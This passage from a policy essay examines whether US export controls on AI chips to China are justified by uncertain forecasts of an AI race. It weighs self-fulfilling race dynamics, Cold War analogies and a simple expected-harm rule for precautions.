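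As a result, nobody can test Schmidt's 2017 prediction. He may have overestimated China from the start, or the controls may have prevented China from overtaking. The AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions have made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis calculated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than five million 910C chips in 2026. These estimates suggest that the controls mattered, but both rely on hypothetical conditions that nobody has observed, and both come from people who want stricter enforcement.

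Forecasts of a race can also affect politics inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told her group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Transformer's article, drawing on work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that the idea of a race to a decisive advantage could be self-fulfilling. If Beijing did begin pooling its chips in 2027, those who predicted it would claim success, and their critics would say the prediction had helped cause it.

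Something like this may have happened with missiles. By 1961 the Kennedy administration knew that the United States was ahead, but it continued a build-up that eventually reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet expansion was a response to the American build-up.

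### The case for acting on uncertain forecasts

Governments often have to act before they can know who is right. A data centre takes a year or more to build, and chips that have reached China are hard to get back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a similar argument against selling large numbers of H200s, which it warns could help China build some of the world's largest data centres and compete with American companies abroad. If Washington restricts sales now and the warning proves exaggerated, it can relax the rules later.

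The reasoning can be put as a simple rule. A precaution is worthwhile if

chance of the danger > cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent

If a danger would do ten times as much harm as the precaution that prevents it, the precaution makes sense whenever the danger is more than 10% likely. If the danger is 20% likely, it would fail to appear four times out of five, and taking the precaution would still have been a good decision each time. So a record of failed warnings does not by itself show that people were wrong to act on them.

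The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for enforcing the existing chip rules. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had recommended an extra $57 million for enforcement, which is tiny beside what either country spends on AI. The AI Futures Project believes strict enforcement could decide whether America's lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts beyond 2035. Its members also say they would rather see both countries agree to stop racing.

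The rule leaves out the possibility that the precaution makes the danger more likely. Suppose a Chinese crash programme would do 100 units of harm, or 60 if the United States had taken a precaution that itself did five. If the chance of the programme is 20% either way, the expected harm is 20 units without the precaution and 17 with it (0.2 × 60 + 5). If the precaution frightens Beijing enough to raise the chance to 30%, the expected harm with it is 23 units, and the United States would have done better to do nothing. The numbers are invented, but supporters and critics of the controls disagree about this effect. Many of them could accept the same estimate of China's present strength and still differ over how Beijing would react.

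Some precautions are unlikely to provoke a rival. In the late 1940s the US government began developing ways to detect a distant atomic explosion, although its analysts thought a Soviet test was years away. On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet test, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the bomb. The flights gave the Soviet Union no reason to hurry, and the US government learned from them that its estimate was wrong before the Soviet Union had announced anything.
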